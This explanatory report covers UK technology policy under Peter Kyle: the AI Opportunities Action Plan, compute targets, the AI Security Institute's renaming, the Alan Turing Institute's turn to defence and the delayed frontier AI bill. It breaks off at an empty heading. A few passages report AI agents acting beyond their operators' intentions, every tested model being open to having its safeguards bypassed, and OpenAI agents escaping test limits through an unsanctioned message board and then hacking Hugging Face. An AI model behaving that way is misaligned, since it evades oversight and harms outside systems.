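# The UK technology department under Peter Kyle, July 2024 to September 2025

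## What did Labour promise on AI, and what did the AI Opportunities Action Plan commit it to?

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was the British ministry responsible for artificial intelligence from February 2023 to July 2026. Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, created it to give science and technology their own seat in the cabinet. Labour won the general election of 4 July 2024, and the next day Keir Starmer, the new prime minister, appointed Peter Kyle to run DSIT. Feryal Clark became junior minister for AI and digital government. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the Covid-19 pandemic, became science minister. Kyle also took over several digital teams from the Cabinet Office, including the Government Digital Service, which builds the state's online services. DSIT therefore courted and oversaw the AI industry, and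 also had to get the rest of government to use AI.

Starmer moved Kyle to the business department on 5 September 2025 and gave DSIT to Liz Kendall. Andy Burnham, who replaced Starmer in July 2026, abolished DSIT within a week of taking office. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AI strategy, public-sector adoption of AI and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, science moved to an enlarged business department, and the Government Digital Service moved to the culture department. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, doubted that anyone would now oversee AI policy as a whole.

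Sunak's government had founded the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a team inside DSIT that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. When Labour took office eight months later, the institute had no legal powers and relied on developers voluntarily letting its staff examine their models, sometimes before release.

Labour's 2024 manifesto pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. To encourage growth, it also promised to support AI firms through the industrial strategy, reduce planning barriers to data centres, and create a National Data Library to bring together existing research programmes. The King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out the new government's legislative programme, was vaguer about regulation. It said the government would "seek to establish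 the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. The accompanying list of bills included no AI bill, and the government never introduced one to Parliament.

### Compute, cancelled and restored

Training and running AI models takes computing power, or compute, from large numbers of specialised chips. In August 2024 DSIT shelved £1.3 billion of compute projects that the Conservatives had announced. Of this, £800 million was for an exascale supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh, capable of a billion billion calculations a second. The other £500 million was for the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of public supercomputers that researchers and small firms can use free of charge. DSIT said the Conservatives had announced the projects without setting aside money for them, which the Conservatives disputed. According to *The AI Research Resource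 and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026), the argument over Edinburgh's funding was protracted. Two AIRR machines already under way, Dawn at Cambridge and Isambard-AI at Bristol, went ahead.

Less than a year later, Labour reversed its decision on Edinburgh. The Spending Review of June 2025 committed up to £750 million to a new national supercomputer there, nominally £50 million less than the project DSIT had dropped. DSIT planned in its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) to bring the machine online in 2027, but EPCC (2026), the Edinburgh centre that will host it, now expects the service to begin in the first quarter of 2028. The building's frame was completed in September 2026 (EPCC, *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build*, 2026).

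If the money really was missing, DSIT could hardly have signed contracts to spend it. But the pause came at a bad moment, because most of Britain's public research computers were due to reach the end of their lives within 18 months of the roadmap. techUK (2025), the technology industry's trade body, complained that a year of inconsistent policy had made the problem worse.

### What Clifford proposed

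Kyle (2025) told Parliament that he had commissioned Matt Clifford in July 2024 to write a plan for AI. Clifford co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in very young technology companies, and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a state funder of high-risk research. He had also helped Sunak prepare the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Starmer endorsed the plan on the day it came out, 13 January 2025, and made Clifford his adviser on AI opportunities. Clifford left that post in summer 2025.

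DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) makes 50 recommendations in three parts. Thirty concern the foundations for AI: compute, data, skills and regulation. Nineteen concern the use of AI, mostly by the state. The third part has one recommendation, for a unit to gain Britain a stake in frontier AI companies.

Clifford expected publicly controlled machines to be the smallest part of the country's supply of compute, behind private data centres in Britain and shared access to machines abroad. The government would have these machines so that it could direct how they were used. Programme directors with wide discretion would give large blocks of time on them to a few projects of national importance, because he thought dividing the time among many projects would achieve little.

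The AI Opportunities Action Plan proposed AI Growth Zones to support private data centres. Large data centres need land, planning consent and a connection to the electricity grid. In the zones, the government would speed up planning decisions and the supply of clean power. The zones would preferably be in places that already have energy capacity, such as former industrial towns. DSIT chose Culham in Oxfordshire, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, as the first. A private partner would build a data centre there, starting at 100 megawatts with plans to reach 500, and some secure capacity would go to the public sector.

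Clifford wanted the National Data Library to choose at least five valuable public datasets to release to researchers and companies. He also wanted it to decide what new data the state should collect, and to offer data together with compute to attract start-ups.

The last and most interventionist recommendation was to create a unit called UK Sovereign AI. It would invest directly in companies, enter joint ventures and recruit founders from abroad. It would also find companies sites and data and introduce them to the security services. In return, Britain would get a share of the profits and some influence over how companies govern frontier AI. Clifford compared the unit's role to that of Japan's industry ministry and Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s.

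Clifford argued that good uses of AI already existed in government but stayed small and isolated. For public services he proposed "Scan > Pilot > Scale". Officials would keep track of what AI can do and match it to problems, with a lead for each of the government's five missions. They would then quickly build or buy small versions, under purchasing rules that add checks only as the sums grow. Central money and a support team would spread whatever worked.

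### What the government agreed to

On the day of the launch, ITPro's *Public sector improvements, infrastructure investment, and AI pothole repairs* reported that Labour planned to implement all 50 recommendations. However, the table in DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025) lists 47 as "Agree" and two as "Partially agree". Those two concerned a copyright-cleared dataset of British media and the use of the immigration system to attract graduates of leading foreign universities. DSIT gave no verdict on the remaining recommendation, which was to reform the copyright rules for text and data mining, and noted only that the government had launched a consultation.

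DSIT weakened many of the recommendations it marked "Agree". Clifford wanted a 10-year investment commitment for compute, but DSIT agreed only to publish a 10-year roadmap. He asked the government to require all regulators to report each year on how they had enabled AI innovation; DSIT agreed only that departments would request this from regulators with significant AI activity. He wanted technical AI staff to be paid at least 75% of the private-sector rate, but DSIT's reply did not mention pay. DSIT said it would "explore" how to take forward six recommendations on the National Data Library. It listed four ways the sovereign AI unit would help companies but left out direct investment, the first item on Clifford's list. Money for direct investment came later, when the government backed the unit with up to £500 million.

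Some of this is normal, because the plan came out months before the Spending Review and DSIT could not promise money the Treasury had not yet allocated. Still, it makes the 47 agreements a weak guide to what the government had bound itself to do.

### Twenty times what?

The target for public compute was among the firmest commitments. Clifford asked for AIRR to grow at least twentyfold by 2030 but gave no starting figure. DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: infographic* (2026) puts capacity at 2 exaFLOPS (billion billion calculations a second) in 2024 and 21 in 2025. Twenty times the 2024 figure would have been 40 exaFLOPS, and Isambard-AI would have provided about half of that almost at once. In its roadmap, DSIT used the higher 2025 figure, which made the target 420 exaFLOPS, with over £1 billion to pay for it.

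Clifford explained in his footnotes why a twentyfold expansion need not cost twenty times as much. He assumed that by 2030 a pound spent on chips would buy eight times the computing power, so the expansion would require only 2.5 times the original spending on chips (20 ÷ 8). But he also assumed that the compute AI needs would grow fourfold a year, which amounts to twentyfold in a little over two years and about a thousandfold in five. Clifford wrote that Britain had to "run to stand still", but on his own figures a twentyfold expansion would leave public researchers further behind the frontier in 2030 than they were in 2025.

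The total that DSIT published in January 2026 was still 21 exaFLOPS. This was the baseline figure and 5% of the target, so none of the twentyfold expansion had arrived. The tenfold rise that DSIT advertised for the previous year came mostly from Isambard-AI, a machine the Conservatives had commissioned. In April 2026 Narayan (2026), Clark's successor as AI minister, still described a resource of two clusters in a written answer to Parliament. Further capacity is on the way. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice updated that July, mentions another machine at Cambridge, called Zenith, and a search for a site for an additional system.

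Salmon reports on a government-commissioned evaluation by the consultancy London Economics, which found that researchers at 43 universities had used the existing machines for 414 projects. Capacity had met demand in the period studied, but the consultants saw signs that demand was starting to strain it. Between November 2025 and November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world rankings, and Dawn from 92nd to 117th. Another consultancy, Technopolis, expects British demand for all kinds of AI compute to grow about thirtyfold by 2031.

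### Twenty-six minutes a day

The second part of the plan was the use of AI in government. Ministers' favourite evidence for it was a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office software. The Government Digital Service ran the trial across departments in the last three months of 2024. Kyle said in a speech that it had 40,000 participants, but the government's written statement says 20,000, which matches the published evaluation.

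The main result was an average saving of 26 minutes a day. This came from a survey in which participants estimated how much time Copilot had saved them on various tasks; nobody timed their work. People are poor judges of how much time they save, and an estimate of time saved on a first draft can leave out the time spent correcting it. Even if the estimate is right, 26 minutes is about 6% of a civil servant's working day. Clifford had written in the Action Plan that assistants could free up to 20% of an employee's time, citing interviews with business leaders.

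The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial of 1,000 licences over the same months and reached a less favourable conclusion. Most users were satisfied, and they wrote emails and summarised reports faster and better with Copilot than colleagues did without it. They were slower at data analysis in Excel, and the work was worse. The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, although the study was not designed mainly to measure this and collected little data on it. The two trials' results are compatible. Staff may well save some minutes on routine writing, but neither trial established what their department gains from the time saved.

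### The case for the plan, and the objections

Industry liked the plan. techUK's *The UK's AI moment* called it ambitious and picked out the compute target, the Growth Zones and the sovereign AI function. Clifford argued that AI is an asymmetric bet, because Britain will still have useful infrastructure and skilled people if progress slows, while a country with no stake in the technology will have no say in how it develops if progress continues. He put the possible gain from adoption at £400 billion by 2030, a figure from a report by the consultancy Public First on Google's impact in the UK. There is now somewhat better evidence for the compute spending. Salmon cites a government-commissioned estimate that each pound of public money will return six pounds, though this is a forecast and most of the money has yet to be spent.

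The bet looks less one-sided once electricity is taken into account. TechRepublic noted at the launch that a shortage of power was already holding up new data centres. DSIT's roadmap calls for at least 6 gigawatts of AI-capable capacity by 2030, three times the data-centre capacity available in 2025 and nearly the output of two nuclear stations the size of Hinkley Point C. The government's answer was to put the zones near power sources, encourage generation on site, and set up an AI Energy Council under Kyle and the energy secretary. Choosing sites by their access to power is sensible and should relieve some of the pressure on the grid. The plans also include small modular reactors, but Britain does not yet have one running.

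Critics also thought DSIT too close to American companies. Ball quotes Gavin Freeguard, formerly of the Institute for Government think tank, who listed deference to "US big tech/AI hype" among the department's failings. There is some support for this view. Clifford's chief example of a homegrown winner in the plan was DeepMind, which Google has owned since 2014, and the first partnerships DSIT listed for its Sovereign AI Unit were with Anthropic, an American company, and Cohere, a Canadian one. Clifford argued that a medium-sized country with little money to spare has to attract foreign capital, and that the sovereign unit existed to get something back for it. Kendall later lowered expectations further, saying of data centres, "We shouldn't try to outrun the US or China", in remarks carried by The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*. That is realistic, though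 it fits poorly with Starmer's promise of an "AI superpower" in his foreword to the government response.

Clifford's own investments also drew criticism, because he had a financial interest in technology start-ups and was advising the state to buy from start-ups, give them compute and invest in them. The government replied that he had declared his interests and that officials were managing them under the usual rules. It could also argue that he only made recommendations and ministers took the decisions, but that defence is weaker because ministers did not reject any of his recommendations.

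The plan covers the dangers of AI only briefly. Clifford recommended continued funding for AISI, which he credited with being the first such institute to test frontier models before deployment, and he called it "essential to act quickly" to settle how the government would regulate those models. DSIT agreed, promising a consultation on legislation and legal status for the institute. But when Clifford weighed the risks of his strategy, he compared investing too little with investing too much, and left out the possibility that the technology itself might do serious harm. He had an excuse, since Kyle had asked him for a plan about opportunities and the law was supposed to deal with the rest. The law did not appear, which left the plan as most of Labour's AI policy.

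### Thirty-eight out of fifty

On 29 January 2026, DSIT published its own assessment of progress, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On*, in which Kendall reported that the government had met 38 of the 50 actions. It had designated five Growth Zones, in Oxfordshire, North Wales, South Wales, Lanarkshire and the North East of England, and attributed £28.2 billion of investment to them. The National Data Library had over £100 million in funding. In 22 local authorities, 1,000 officials were using Minute, a transcription tool, and AI was assisting with a third of NHS chest X-rays.

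The government said it had "met our commitments" against 38 actions, which measures progress against what DSIT promised in its response, including where that response used softer verbs. DSIT listed moving the Growth Zones "from designation to delivery" among the work still to do. The X-ray work owes a lot to a £21 million diagnostics fund that was already paying for AI diagnostic tools when Clifford wrote the plan, and he cited it as an example to copy.

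The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) and Hersey (2026), in *In UK's plan for AI-fueled growth, real progress on regulation is hard*, both found the least progress in regulation. Lewis Silkin graded the year "a solid C", perhaps a B minus, and counted only half of the regulatory recommendations as met. One unfinished item was an economy-wide sandbox in which companies could try out AI products that existing rules hold back. A year after the plan, the government had got only as far as a call for evidence.

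## What changed at the AI Safety Institute and the Alan Turing Institute?

The Action Plan left the dangers of AI mostly to the AI Safety Institute (AISI). On 14 February 2025, a month after the plan came out, Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming AISI the AI Security Institute. In July he wrote to the Alan Turing Institute, a research charity that depends heavily on public money, telling it to put defence and national security first. Both decisions pushed state-funded AI research towards security, but AISI was already doing most of the work its new name described, while the Turing's work had ranged across health, the environment and many other subjects.

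The renaming came days after the AI Action Summit in Paris, where Britain and the United States declined to sign a closing declaration that France, India and China signed. The declaration covered inclusive AI, reducing digital divides and international frameworks for governing the technology. Observers had expected President Trump's administration to refuse, but Britain's refusal was more of a surprise, as Meyer (2025) reported in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*. The government cited concerns about "global governance" and national security. Meyer took the refusal and the new name as signs that Britain was aligning itself with Washington. The timing is consistent with that reading, although a government worried about national security could have chosen the name without American influence.

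### What Kyle announced in Munich

The main new element in the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, was a criminal misuse team, which AISI would run jointly with the Home Office, the interior ministry. One of the team's first subjects was the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. AISI would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm, and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises the country on computer security. The release also announced a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic.

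In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle added an instruction to test models from any country, whether or not their developers had released them openly. He had just mentioned DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model had startled the industry a few weeks earlier. Britain would share the test results with its allies but not with the public.

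Kyle ruled out two subjects for AISI, bias and freedom of speech. He said its staff were scientists and should not be deciding what counts as discrimination. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, to say that DSIT was dealing with bias elsewhere. It was using the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of ways to reduce bias, and its work on AI assurance, the checks that show whether a system is fit to use.

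AISI kept its research on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and loss of control, the possibility that people will be unable to direct or stop an advanced AI system. The press release did not mention loss of control, and Meyer, whose article first appeared hours before Kyle's speech in Munich, wrote that AISI no longer seemed to be focusing on it. Kyle said in the speech that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and that AISI's researchers wanted to understand how it might happen. He made the point more mildly to Onwurah, citing a warning in the 2025 International AI Safety Report that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

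### How much of AISI's work changed?

The government described the change as a "renewed focus", but Kyle said in the press release that the "work of the AI Security Institute won't change". Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, said its focus had been on security from the start. UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), the version of Kyle's written statement that a minister repeated to the Lords, says the new name reflects "the priorities they have always focussed on".

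"Always" is too strong, because Sunak had also asked AISI to look at how AI might manipulate public opinion, or reinforce prejudice when emergency services and transport systems rely on it. AISI had invited grant applications on those subjects. Before the renaming, the government had announced £8.5 million in grants, under AISI's direction, for research on the effects of AI, including systemic risks to society.

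The first grant scheme after the renaming had a narrower purpose. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million programme offering up to £200,000 per project for work on problems such as preventing misuse and protecting critical systems from failure. But AISI continued its research on society. It later published a large experimental study in *Science*, featured on its website, of how conversational AI persuades people. The study's subject is close to the question about public opinion that Sunak had set.

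AISI published a research agenda on 6 May 2025. According to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), it came with a refined mission to improve understanding of the most serious risks from AI and build evidence for policymakers. By October, the government listed those risks as cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, criminal misuse and "risks from autonomous systems", according to Lloyd's parliamentary answer *AI Security Institute* (2025). Criminal misuse was the only one of these that Kyle had presented as new in Munich.

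The clearest sign that the government was still concerned about losing control of AI was the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund that AISI launched in July 2025. It supports research into making advanced AI systems behave as people intend and remain under human control. Its partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic.

The initial funding also suggests continuity rather than a large expansion. DSIT gave AISI £66 million for 2025/26, the first financial year under the new name. The Spending Review of June 2025 then set aside £240 million, which DSIT (2025), in its R&D plans to 2029/2030, divided into £60 million a year for the four years from 2026/27. That is a cash cut of about 9% in 2026/27, followed by three years of flat funding that inflation would reduce in real terms. DSIT says in a footnote that the money is to "maintain current operations".

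AISI nevertheless became a substantial organisation. Kyle claimed in Munich that it was already the largest government team in the world working on AI's capabilities and risks. By March 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 advanced models, according to DSIT's annual report (2026). AISI's website lists Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, as interim director, and Geoffrey Irving, who had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as chief scientist.

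AISI was promised more money only after DSIT had gone and the institute had moved to the Cabinet Office. In October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, promised it an additional £120 million, half as much again as the four-year settlement, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). By then the government had new reasons to worry about loss of control. In September, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, had told Parliament about a series of incidents over the summer in which AI agents, left to work for hours or days, took consequential actions their operators had not intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had each reported cases. AISI's tests also showed that the length of the hacking and other cyber tasks that models could finish reliably had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend.

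### Bias and independence

In February 2025, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies how AI affects society, told Meyer that the harms from bias and discrimination were well established but that the government no longer seemed to treat them as a priority. Ministers had promised to tackle these harms through AISI, and Birtwistle could not see who would do so now.

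Kyle's letter to Onwurah answered this only in part. A programme that helps people develop remedies for bias is useful, but it does a different job from a team of specialists with early access to the most powerful models. His argument that scientists should not decide what counts as discrimination is also weaker than it sounds. Scientists can measure whether a model gives different advice to people with different names, much as AISI measured persuasion, even though what a society should tolerate is a political question. A better defence would have been that AISI is small, and that few other bodies can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, while many universities can test for bias. Kyle came close to this when he said AISI should concentrate on the most serious risks.

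The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the large technology companies, was more concerned about the military connection. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, said that frontier models are vulnerable to cyber-attack and that adversaries may be able to extract sensitive data used in their training. She welcomed the possibility that AISI would investigate this. She also warned that "superficial scrutiny" in the name of security could lead evaluators to declare the models safe before they were ready for defence use, and she wanted evaluators to be insulated from partnerships with industry.

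Part of this objection did not apply to what Kyle had announced. AISI and the defence laboratory were to assess "dual-use" scientific capabilities, meaning whether a model could help somebody build a weapon. Kyle did not ask AISI to assess whether the armed forces can safely rely on a model, which is a separate question. AISI had not been declaring models safe, either. In the same speech, Kyle reported that every model it had tested was vulnerable to attempts to get round its safeguards.

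Khlaaf's point about independence is harder to answer because AISI has no legal powers and needs the goodwill of the companies it examines. Kyle assured them that testing was "not a barrier to market access", so a bad result need not delay a release. The American government can also restrict AISI's access to models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) judged AISI "highly effective" and credited its early tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. But it also described how the White House asked companies in September 2026 to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. AISI regained access after 17 days.

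### The Turing before Kyle's letter

David Cameron's government set up the Alan Turing Institute in 2015 as a national institute for data science, and AI was added to its remit two years later. Unlike AISI, which is part of the government, the Turing has its own trustees. Its research has covered health, the environment, defence and, more recently, the ethics of AI.

The Alan Turing Institute's public funding was £100 million over five years, an average of £20 million a year, though people often quote the total without the period. In *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower*, the UK government announced in 2024 that it would provide £50 million of new funding over the five years, doubling the total to £100 million. The Alan Turing Institute (2024) described the award as "core funding of £100M over the next five years".

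The money followed a five-yearly review for the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, the part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) that funds the institute. UKRI's *Review to shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* reported that the reviewers praised the institute's work and recommended another five years of funding, with conditions on its governance. The BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* reported that the review found "a clear need" for changes to the institute's governance and leadership. Late in 2024, 93 employees signed a letter saying they lacked confidence in the institute's leaders.

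Jean Innes, the chief executive since 2023, was by then trying to narrow the institute's work. She said in March 2025 that it would concentrate on a small number of practical problems. In April its chief scientist, Mark Girolami, said it would take forward 22 of its 104 projects. Kyle intervened three months later, so his letter did not start this narrowing.

### What Kyle demanded

In the letter, addressed to Douglas Gurr, the chair of the trustees, Kyle said he wanted the institute to prioritise defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities", roughly the ability to build and run AI without depending on other countries. It would have to reorient its other work to support this. He also suggested changing the leadership team to suit the "renewed purpose". The government had just published a defence review that called for much greater use of AI, and Starmer had signed up to NATO's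 target of spending 5% of national income on defence and related security by 2035.

Staff alleged that Kyle had threatened to withdraw the institute's funding. In the letter, he wrote more cautiously that it should continue to receive the money it needed to carry out its reforms, but that further investment would depend on "delivery of the vision" he had set out, and that the government might review the longer-term arrangement the following year. The existing grant was not in immediate danger, but doubt about the next one is enough to change the plans of a charity that needs to hire researchers for several years at a time.

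A minister later described this more mildly, telling Parliament that Kyle had written "proposing a set of changes" (Lloyd, 2025, *Alan Turing Institute*). The trustees could in principle have declined, but Kyle had linked the proposal to the institute's main source of core funding.

Innes and Gurr accepted on 15 August. They agreed to "step up" defence and security work and build closer relations with officials in both fields, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to 'step up' defence work after government pressure* (2025). They said health and environmental research would continue where it served the government's missions and the interests of private and philanthropic funders. Meanwhile, whistleblowers had complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, accusing the institute's leaders of misusing public funds and failing to deliver on its mission.

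Innes announced her resignation on 4 September, the day before Starmer moved Kyle out of DSIT. She said the transformation was concluding and it was the right time for new leadership. Some staff thought her departure was not enough, and one told Times Higher Education that long-serving board members and executives should go too (*UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*, 2025).

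The institute then closed, completed or spun out 78 projects that did not fit its new strategy. Kyle's letter does not seem to have caused this, although Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* presented it as a result of the letter. By the earlier figures, taking forward only 22 of 104 projects would already have removed 82. Kyle probably influenced what the institute did next more than how much it cut. It announced a programme to protect energy, transport and utilities from cyber-attack, and its board asked Blythe Crawford, a former air commodore in the Royal Air Force, how it could best support the government's ambitions in defence and intelligence.

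### Whose institute was it?

DSIT argued that the Turing was independent but "heavily reliant on public funding", so it was fair for the government to have some say in its future. The funder's reviewers, 93 staff and the whistleblowers had all found fault with how the institute was run. It also needed a reason to exist alongside university departments and companies, and Kyle asked it for research that neither could or would do. Defence research is a reasonable candidate, since much of it needs security clearance and access to government data. Louis Mosley, who runs the British arm of Palantir, told the BBC that the change was a good idea, though his company sells software to the armed forces and so has an interest in the matter.

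The institute's poor management did not necessarily mean it was working on the wrong subjects. Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who co-chairs a parliamentary group on AI, objected to using defence research as "cover for broader institutional failure", though not to defence research itself. He said that making it virtually the institute's only work was a perversion of its original mission. He wanted a national body that could give dispassionate advice on the ethics and regulation of AI. Harin Sellahewa, a computing professor at the University of Buckingham, warned in Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025) that the change in focus could shut out many academics and that the Turing could lose its standing as the national institute.

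Clement-Jones was right to separate the complaints about management from the choice of defence over health. The complaints justified new leaders and closer scrutiny from the funder, but they gave little support to that choice. Kyle was entitled to say what the state wanted to buy with its money. Recommending changes in a charity's leadership was less proper for a minister, because its trustees are supposed to make that decision, and particularly in a letter that also discussed their funding. Governments are least likely to fund the kind of ethics work Clement-Jones valued, because some of it would criticise ministers. Managers reportedly told staff in September that digital society and policy did not interest the government.

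In November 2025 Lloyd still described defence as one of the Turing's three "grand challenges", alongside health and the environment. In spring 2026, the panel for UKRI's midterm review, described in *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, recommended a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core. The panel found clear evidence of scientific excellence but called the institute's strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". It also wanted the Turing to bring back external scientific advice, which suggests that the restructuring had not resolved the institute's governance problems. The review, which UKRI described as independent, lends weight to Kyle's diagnosis. It is weaker evidence for his choice of defence as the institute's focus, because the panel was judging the Turing against national priorities that ministers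 had already set.

George Williamson became chief executive of the Turing in 2026, after running the government unit that builds equipment for Britain's spies. *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) summarises his interview with the *Guardian*, in which he said the main focus would be "national resilience", from guarding critical systems to detecting disinformation by foreign states. The Turing could also build smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups, without trying to match the spending of the frontier companies. The US government had temporarily blocked foreign access to Anthropic's best models that June, which made it easier to argue for sovereign AI than when Kyle wrote his letter. *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that a further review at the end of November found "positive progress" on value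 for money. Some critics had earlier called for the government to wind the institute down.

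## Why was the frontier AI bill never introduced, and what did the agreements with AI companies do?

AISI can test a new model only if the company that built it agrees. Labour intended its frontier AI bill to end that dependence, and in late 2024 Kyle twice told parliamentary committees what the bill would contain. The bill was then delayed, and Kyle signed voluntary agreements with some of the companies it would have regulated.

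### What the bill would have done

Kyle described the bill in evidence to the Lords Science and Technology Committee on 5 November 2024 (*Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2024). It would compel developers to submit their models for testing before release. It would also turn AISI from a team inside DSIT into an arm's-length body, a public organisation that ministers fund but do not run day to day. Kyle said this would give AISI "a bit of independence and a long-term future". The next day he told a *Financial Times* conference that he would legislate within a year.

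On 3 December he repeated both points to MPs, as recorded in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024), and did more to reassure the industry. He said he was "merely" putting the existing voluntary code into law, and only for frontier AI. Existing regulators would deal with AI in their own fields once companies had deployed it. He did not want a law that tried to list every possible use of the technology.

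There was no single voluntary code, and Kyle later had the transcript clarified to say that he meant the commitments companies had made at the AI safety summits. At Bletchley in November 2023, leading developers had supported government testing of new models before and after release. At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies had promised to publish their methods for managing severe risks, and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep within limits they had set themselves. Turning such promises into legal duties would have taken more than the word "merely" suggests, because Parliament would have had to decide which developers the law covered, how long AISI would have with a model, and whether a company could use a model internally before submitting it.

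The bill would also have had to settle what happened if AISI found a model unsafe. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked Kyle whether AISI would have the "teeth to step in" in that case. Kyle said the dangers had to be taken very seriously but did not promise any such power. The bill he described would have guaranteed AISI access to a model but left the company to decide whether to release it, which is a modest reading of the manifesto's "binding regulation".

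The change to AISI's status was arguably the more important half of the planned bill. Kyle told MPs that he wanted the institute's objectives set in statute so that no minister could play games with it, "including me". Ten weeks later he renamed it and told it not to work on bias. If its remit had been in statute, he might still have made these changes, but he would probably have needed Parliament's agreement.

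### How the bill slipped

After the King's Speech of July 2024, ministers planned a short bill covering only the most powerful models, and some in Labour hoped to have it ready by Christmas. In January 2025, DSIT's response to the Action Plan promised a consultation on legislation. In February, Vallance said there was "no bill at the moment", and the *Guardian* reported that ministers had put it off until the summer. By June, Kyle wanted a wider bill that would deal with copyright as well as safety, which would have to wait until 2026, after the next King's Speech. The proposed testing law lapsed in Starmer's last months as prime minister.

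The *Guardian*'s sources said ministers delayed the bill in February because they wanted to stay in step with the new Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The timing fits the first reason quite well. JD Vance, the US vice-president, had attacked excessive regulation of AI at the Paris summit that month, and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. But Kyle first described the bill to peers on the day of the American election, and repeated the promise to MPs four weeks after Trump had won. If the new administration changed his mind, it did so after it had begun to make its views on AI regulation known.

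There is more direct evidence that ministers worried about investment. Kyle told peers that £24.3 billion of the £63 billion pledged at the government's investment summit in October 2024 was directly related to AI. When he promised MPs that he would not disturb the "regulatory level" set by the voluntary commitments, he added that this was "incredibly important to the sector, which might be listening". It is harder to see why this bill would have worried anyone, since the leading companies had already accepted testing and a duty to continue would have been a small burden. The companies may have worried more about what Parliament would add. Kyle complained at the same hearing that peers had just tabled 230 amendments to his data bill, and a bill on frontier AI would have given them another chance to raise other grievances about the technology.

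Copyright was the largest of those grievances, but it explains only the second postponement. Ministers had already postponed the short bill once before they decided to widen it. The companies and the government largely agreed on the fairly narrow question the short bill covered, but adding copyright tied that question to one on which there was no agreement.

Ministers also seem to have been unsure what they wanted to regulate. A senior Labour source told the *Guardian* in February 2025 that there were still no firm proposals for the law's contents, three months after Kyle had described it to Parliament. The confusion over the "voluntary code" also suggests this uncertainty. Of the four explanations, this one and the fear of losing investment have the best support. Both would have made it easier for ministers to give way to American pressure, since they had no finished bill to defend.

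### Early or late

Kyle made a good case for legislating early. He said none of the MPs in the room "could go on TV and justify" leaving such a powerful technology to a voluntary code. In late 2024 the government had a large majority, and the companies had already accepted the principle of testing. It is easiest to make such a commitment binding while the companies still intend to keep it. Legislation also takes a year or more, and the models improve in the meantime. The bill would probably have done little harm to Britain's competitive position, because the European Union's duties on developers of general-purpose models applied from August 2025 and went well beyond what Kyle had proposed.

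Public opinion also favoured regulation. In a speech on 4 June 2026, a peer urged the government to legislate and quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute's judgement that the government's approach was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

One argument for waiting is that researchers are still working out how to test these systems, so a law that named particular tests would soon be out of date. Compulsion might also get AISI less than goodwill does. A company that wants to help may share early versions of a model and details of its safeguards, whereas one that is complying with a statute may hand over what its lawyers advise. And if a law written in 2024 had required companies to submit models before release, it might not have covered accidents during their own testing. In July 2026, according to Onwurah's letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of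 Commons, 2026), several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets.

These are good reasons to keep technical standards out of the statute, but weaker reasons to leave AISI without a right to see models or its own legal status. Parliament could have granted both in 2025 without knowing which tests were best, and left the tests to the institute.

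### What the companies signed

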